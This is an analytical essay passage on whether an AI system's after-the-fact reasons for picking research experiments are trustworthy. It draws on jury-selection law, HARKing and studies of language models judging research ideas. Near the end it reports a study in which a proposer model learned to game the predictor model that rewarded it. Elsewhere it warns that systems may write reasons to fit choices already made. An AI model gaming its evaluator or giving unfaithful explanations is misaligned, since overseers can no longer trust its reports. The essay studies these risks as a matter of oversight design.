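American lawyers can remove some prospective jurors without explaining why, but since *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) they may not do so because of race. The side that objects to a removal must first present enough evidence to suggest discrimination. The lawyer who removed the juror can then offer a neutral explanation, and the judge decides whether the removal was discriminatory (Offit 2022). Like the Court in the census case, the judge is looking for the real reason, but usually has much less evidence.

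*Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications* (Sommers and Norton, 2007) tested how easily people produce neutral explanations. Participants played a prosecutor who had to remove one of two prospective jurors. One was familiar with police misconduct and the other was sceptical about statistics, and the researchers varied which of them was Black. Participants were more likely to remove a juror when he was Black. Yet according to *Negotiating Peremptory Challenges*, 96% gave the juror's familiarity with misconduct or his scepticism about statistics as their most important reason. They had not been told about *Batson*, so the legal rule can't have made them avoid mentioning race.

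A prosecutor could sensibly object to either juror, so each explanation was respectable. As with the employers who changed how much they valued education, the bias lay in which respectable reason people chose to act on. Judges sometimes reject such explanations. A document from the New Jersey Courts describes the *Minetos* lawsuit, in which lawyers said they had removed a man partly because he didn't think people necessarily needed to speak English at work. His view was relevant to the plaintiff's claim, but she still won her *Batson* challenge. The judge, Constance Baker Motley, thought that removals without stated reasons inherently invite corruption of the judicial process.

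Sommers and Norton could detect the bias because they saw many people choose between the same two jurors with the races swapped. A trial judge can't ask a lawyer to choose again with the races swapped, but the laboratory can run a similar test on its system. It could rewrite the proposal for experiment A so that the experiment still cleans the data but also changes three other things, then see whether the system still picks it.

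## Justifying research choices made by outcome-trained judgment

Scientists routinely publish the kind of after-the-fact reasoning that courts refuse to accept from agencies. In *Is the Scientific Paper a Fraud?*, a talk for BBC radio, the biologist Peter Medawar (1963) argued that the standard research paper misrepresents the thinking behind the work, even when every fact in it is true. It presents the results first and interprets them in a discussion at the end, as if the author had gathered observations with an open mind and then noticed what they meant. Medawar thought that nobody works this way, because scientists begin with a guess that determines which observations are worth making. He wanted papers to put the discussion first, and scientists to admit that they often can't retrace how they got their ideas.

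The scientists Medawar describes hide a guess they started with. *HARKing* ("hypothesizing after the results are known"), by the psychologist Norbert Kerr (1998), describes nearly the opposite fault. An author gets an unexpected result, thinks of a hypothesis that would explain it, and writes the introduction as though the hypothesis had come first.

Kerr's version does more damage because it makes the results look like stronger evidence than they are. Suppose a researcher tests 20 unrelated hypotheses, all false, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. If she reports only the hypothesis that "worked" and says she had predicted it, readers will think the chance of a false alarm was 5%.

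In *The Costs of HARKing* (2022), another psychologist, Mark Rubin, disputes that HARKing is harmful. He argues that each of the twelve costs Kerr listed is misconceived, due to something else, unsupported by evidence, or likely to be limited by peer review and open data. He thinks readers can judge whether a hypothesis follows from existing theory and evidence without knowing when the author thought of it.

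Rubin is right that the quality of a theoretical argument doesn't depend on when it was made. But readers can't tell from the argument how many other hypotheses the author tried. Preregistration, in which researchers deposit a dated plan of their hypotheses and tests before they collect data, gives readers that information. It doesn't show where a hypothesis came from. A researcher can choose an experiment on a hunch, invent a respectable hypothesis the next day and preregister it, and the experiment will still test that hypothesis fairly.

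The system that picked experiment A claimed only afterward that errors in the data limit accuracy, so the claim can't have caused the pick. But if the laboratory records the claim before running A, it can treat it as a prediction and check whether it was right. The result won't show why the system picked A.

### Reasoning before judging a research idea

Writing out reasons before making a choice can change the choice. Gong and colleagues tested whether doing so helps, using 120 short descriptions of management studies, 30 from each of four journal tiers. The descriptions left out methods and results, so a judge had to guess the tier from the idea alone.

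| Judge | Correct tier (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 |
| Average of 11 leading models without special training | 31.1 |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning to reason first | 40.3 |
| Majority vote of journal editors and board members | 41.6 |
| Four models fine-tuned on tiers alone | 55.0 to 59.2 |

The editors' figure excludes 31 descriptions on which their votes tied. The models that learned from tiers alone beat the one that learned to reason by at least 14.7 points. Gong and colleagues think research taste is hard to break into steps, and they cite the jam study as a sign that putting a judgment into words can make it worse.

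Other differences could explain part of the gap. The reasoning model and the fine-tuned models were built from different base models. The researchers also sampled the reasoning model's answers and averaged the results over eight attempts, but used the single most probable tier from each fine-tuned model. Sampling tends to lower accuracy, because a model that assigns 60% probability to the right tier will still pick another one 40% of the time.

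The third difference is the reward, which gave the reasoning model 1 point for the right tier and 0.3 for a neighbouring one. If the model could not tell which tier was right, it would earn 0.4 points on average by naming one of the two middle tiers, but only 0.325 by naming the top or bottom one. The reward therefore encouraged cautious answers, but the test counted an answer as wrong even if it missed by only one tier. To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers would have to train one base model both ways and score both versions by the same rule.

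Gong and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 with and without extended reasoning on 1,520 descriptions from eight fields. It was right 31.2% of the time with reasoning and 32.3% without. This comparison keeps the model the same, but the model was barely better than guessing in either case. Because it had little skill for reasoning to impair, the result is almost no evidence of how reasoning affects a judge that has some skill.

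### When the reasons and the answer disagree

The reasoning model received no reward when its final answer differed from the tier its written reasoning supported. It still gave some mismatched answers, and its accuracy on those was much lower. When its reasoning and answer agreed, it did almost as well as the fine-tuned models.

A mismatch between the system's stated reasons and its choice is a useful warning because anyone can spot it without knowing the right answer. If the system argues that B is more promising and then picks A, the laboratory should look again before spending money. A match is much weaker evidence, because a system that writes its reasons to fit a choice it has already made will always produce one, and a reward that penalizes mismatches encourages it to write that way.

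The fine-tuned models wrote no reasons, but their agreement and confidence also helped indicate which answers were likely to be wrong. When all four agreed on a management study's tier, they were right on 36 of 51 descriptions (71%). When only two agreed, accuracy was 35%. Across the eight fields, the 10% of answers the models were most confident in were right 94.6% of the time on average, but the editors' confidence didn't distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. The laboratory could therefore check the system's confidence, or train a second system and see whether the two agree, before asking for an explanation.

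All these scores measure agreement with journals, not the ability to recognize good ideas. A strong idea may end up in a weak journal because the research was carried out badly, and Gong and colleagues warn that editors and reviewers may favour incremental work over novel work. A model whose reasoning led to a better judgment than the editors' would score lower for it. Editors' standards also change. A model trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent papers, partly because it rated too many of them exceptional, while the same model trained on recent papers scored 58.3%.

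### Forecasting which idea will win

Mule and colleagues avoid the problem of editors' tastes by having their models predict which of two ideas scored higher on a standard test. The models see each pair in both orders and get credit only if they pick the winner both times, so random guessing scores 25%.

Their abstract gives 30% as the score for untrained models of this size, but that figure fits only Llama 3.1, one of the two models they tried. The other, Qwen3-8B, which they trained to reach 77.1%, started at 20.1%, or 25.3% when it could reason first, which is no better than guessing.

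They trained several versions of Qwen3-8B to write reasons, and the reasons differed greatly between versions. The table shows how each version did on the main test, on 705 pairs from fields outside language processing, and on 1,750 pairs that Wen and colleagues assembled for *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*.

| Training | Reasons it wrote | Main test (%) | Other fields (%) | Wen and colleagues' pairs (%) |
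|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winners only | None | 77.1 | 45.7 | 63.4 |
| Rewards only | Incoherent or repetitive | 72.7 | 46.0 | 65.9 |
| Arguments from papers, then rewards (first method) | Coherent | 71.4 | 48.4 | 61.8 |
| Arguments from papers, then rewards (second method) | Short and often superficial | 71.4 | 49.1 | 67.5 |
| Arguments by GPT-5, then rewards | Coherent | 68.9 | 41.1 | 56.5 |

On familiar material, every version that wrote reasons did worse than the one that only named the winner. On unfamiliar material, the version trained by the second method did best. Its 3.4-point lead in other fields could be due to chance, but its 4.1-point lead on the larger set probably isn't.

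The models' written reasons don't support the conclusion that reasoning helps a judge with unfamiliar problems. The most accurate version on unfamiliar pairs sometimes justified its choice by saying that an idea was "more recent", although neither description contained a date. On Wen and colleagues' pairs, the two versions with the worst reasons were more accurate than both versions with coherent reasons. Rewarding a model for right answers may have taught it something that transfers better, regardless of the reasons it wrote.

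The sample arguments also differed in whether their writers knew the results. One set came from published papers, covering 170 pairs in which a paper had compared both ideas and explained why one did better. These explanations were late in Kerr's sense, because their writers knew the results. GPT-5 wrote the other set without being told the winner, and the researchers kept only the arguments that reached the right answer. Before any rewards, the model scored 37.5% after learning from the papers' explanations. It scored 25.5%, no better than guessing, after learning from GPT-5's arguments, although there were far more of them.

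Explanations by people who had seen the results therefore taught more than arguments that merely reached the right conclusion. The two sets also differ in length and style, so seeing the results may not be the reason. But a researcher who has seen one method beat another may know why it won, while GPT-5 could only guess.

Models without this training don't respond consistently to reasoning either. According to Mule and colleagues, Wen and colleagues found that models did worse at this kind of comparison when they reasoned before answering. Mule and colleagues saw Llama 3.1 fall from 30.0% to 27.4% when asked to reason first, but GPT-5 rise from 57.7% to 61.1% as it thought for longer.

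### Citations, expert opinion and real experiments

A model that writes its reasons before answering can still become a good judge. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Scientific Judge to compare two papers from the same field and period, write out its reasoning, and say which had more citations. They rewarded it only for the right answer. The best version scored 82.7%, up from 69.7% before training, where an answer counted only if it was right whichever order the papers appeared in. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The judge also did well on papers published after its training period, and at predicting which of two conference submissions reviewers had rated higher.

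This is good evidence that written reasoning doesn't prevent a model from learning to judge research, but it doesn't show that the reasoning helped. The main comparisons are with models that had no such training, and a version trained on the answers alone might have done better or worse. In one example, the judge compared a new training algorithm with a method for generating training examples. It assumed that both papers had been well received, and picked the algorithm on the grounds that training algorithms stay relevant for longer. The choice was correct, but the same reason would apply to almost any algorithm.

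Tong and colleagues next used a smaller version of the judge to train a model that proposes ideas. Three other language models preferred its proposals to those of the untrained model 81.5% of the time. Nobody carried the proposals out, which matters because AI-written ideas can look better on paper than in practice. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out an idea written by either an expert or a language model. Reviewers had rated the models' ideas higher at the proposal stage. Once they saw the finished projects, their ratings fell further for the models' ideas than for the experts' on every measure, and the models' advantage disappeared.

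*IdeaTaste* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Experts compared AI proposals with published papers without knowing which was which, and the proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. A proposal is partly an argument for doing the work, so a reviewer who funds the best-argued one may be rewarding the quality that models produce most easily.

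Opinions of a proposal can't reveal this kind of error. Anthropic's *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) say in *TasteVal* that *TASTE* scores a model against experts' preferences, not against the results of the research. If the experts share a mistaken idea of what makes a proposal good, a model will score better by sharing it.

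Jaffe and Sherburn score models on real results instead. The model plans experiments for one of eight machine-learning problems, and a separate AI agent writes the code, runs it and reports back. They measure how much computing time the model needs to match the best human expert. If the expert reached a score in 40 hours and the model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a wide uncertainty range (1.15 to 4.37).

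Thinking for longer seemed to help here. An older model, Opus 5.0, had a higher multiplier when it wrote more while planning. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested a version that had to keep thinking between experiments. Its multiplier was 1.38 times that of the same model at its highest ordinary setting, though this gain could be due to chance (0.86 to 2.18). On Taste-Bench, where models choose once between two directions, more reasoning made almost no difference. A likely reason for the difference is that a model planning a series of experiments gets new evidence to reason about after each one.

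Before an experiment, the version that had to keep thinking often wrote down numerical predictions and the results that would make it stop, in effect preregistering its work. It also searched the literature more widely, so we can't tell whether the predictions caused any of the improvement.

### What nobody has compared

The comparisons by Gong, Mule, Wen and their colleagues are the closest to the laboratory's problem because they test judgments made with and without written reasons. In all of these comparisons, the reasons came before the answer. Scientific Judge also reasons before answering, and TasteVal varies how much a model thinks, not whether it has to explain its answer.

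The laboratory's system would instead pick an experiment first, using judgment learned from results, and then be asked why. The reasoning models' lower scores don't show that this request would do harm, because those models had learned to judge by a different method. The laboratory's system would keep its training and only have to explain its choice as well.

These studies also do not show whether the stated reasons were faithful. They score the answers, and although Mule and colleagues checked the reasons for coherence, a coherent argument can be invented as easily as a superficial one. The figures are therefore more useful for deciding how a laboratory should train its system than for deciding what to do with the system's explanations.

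### Three ways to use the system's reasons

The laboratory could let the reasons change the pick, attach them to a pick that is already final, or give them to a reviewer who can veto the pick. To compare these options, suppose the system picks the better of two experiments 77% of the time, and overturning its pick means running the other one. By the earlier formula for two options, overturning picks raises accuracy only if wrong picks are overturned at more than 3.3 times the rate of right ones (0.77 / 0.23).

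The table applies this to rates from experiments described earlier. None of those experiments involved research choices, so the last column shows only how much depends on the quality of the check.

| Source of the rates | Right picks overturned (%) | Wrong picks overturned (%) | Resulting accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0 | 77 |
| People justifying their own answers to logic problems | 24 | 20 | 63 |
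| People judging what they thought was a stranger's argument | 43 | 69 | 60 |
| A model looking for specific errors in competition mathematics | 4 | 78 | 92 |

**Reasons that may change the pick.** In this design, the system picks A, makes its case and picks again. This is the riskiest design for a system that learned from results, because the arguments it can write may favour B even when A is the better pick. The second row of the table is discouraging, though its data come from people. A system might do better if its case contained something new, such as a calculation showing that A won't fit the budget. The laboratory could therefore allow a change only when the system names a specific fact that rules out its first pick, not merely when the other case is more appealing.

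When the system's reasons accompany a final pick, its accuracy stays at 77% whatever it writes. The danger is that persuasive reasons could hide a bad pick. The head of the laboratory could limit this risk by deciding how much to spend on A before she reads the case for it.

She gains a prediction she can test. "Errors in the data limit accuracy" is too vague to score, so the system should also predict specific results, for example that A will cut the model's errors by a fifth and that most of the improvement will come on examples whose labels were wrong. If A succeeds but the improvement appears elsewhere, the system chose well but gave a bad reason. After 50 such projects, the laboratory would know how often the results confirm the system's reasons, and whether picks with confirmed reasons do better than the rest.

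Models can already make predictions of this kind with some skill. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions and earlier results. The models' error was about halfway between the error from repeating the previous score and the smallest error that random variation allows. A correct prediction wouldn't prove that it caused the choice of experiment, but the laboratory could use it when planning the next one.

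A reviewer who may use the stated reasons to veto the system's pick can contribute something the system lacks. On the 89 management studies where the editors' votes weren't tied, someone who always knew whether to believe the editors or a pair of fine-tuned models would have been right 77.5% of the time, far more often than the editors alone. Nobody has that knowledge, so 77.5% is an upper limit, but it shows that the editors caught some of the models' errors.

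But a reviewer also rejects good picks. At the table's rates for an argument believed to be a stranger's, she would reject wrong picks only 1.6 times as often as right ones. When the system is usually right, that would do more harm than good.

A veto would do less damage if it led to a small trial of both experiments instead of a switch to B. At the same rates, the reviewer would approve about half the picks, and 86% of those would be right. The other half would go to trial, where a mistaken veto uses some time and money but doesn't replace a good experiment with a bad one. Small trials make sense here only if they are quick and inexpensive and predict how the full experiment will turn out.

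The laboratory should also avoid training the system to win the reviewer's approval. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, trained a model to propose changes to other language models, and rewarded it according to another model's predictions of how well each change would work. During training, the predictor's accuracy at ranking pairs of proposals fell from 72% to 37%, which is worse than chance, because the proposer learned to suggest the kinds of change that the predictor overrated. For example, the predictor predicted that one kind of change would help when it made the model worse, and that kind rose from 30% to 79% of proposals.

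The researchers largely prevented this by regularly running the proposals that the predictor rated highest and giving it the results. Its accuracy then stayed at 61% or above. Their predictor judged proposals, not the reasons for them, but a system could learn to exploit a reviewer's taste in arguments in the same way. The laboratory would have to reward the system for experiments that work. It would also have to run some of the experiments the reviewer vetoed, to find out which objections were mistaken.

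The laboratory could compare all three designs directly on past projects, because it already knows which experiments succeeded. The comparison should include a fourth condition, in which the reviewer reads an argument for the same pick, written by a model that had no part in choosing it. If she catches as many bad picks with that argument as with the system's own, the system's account of its choice adds nothing to her review that another competent advocate couldn't supply.
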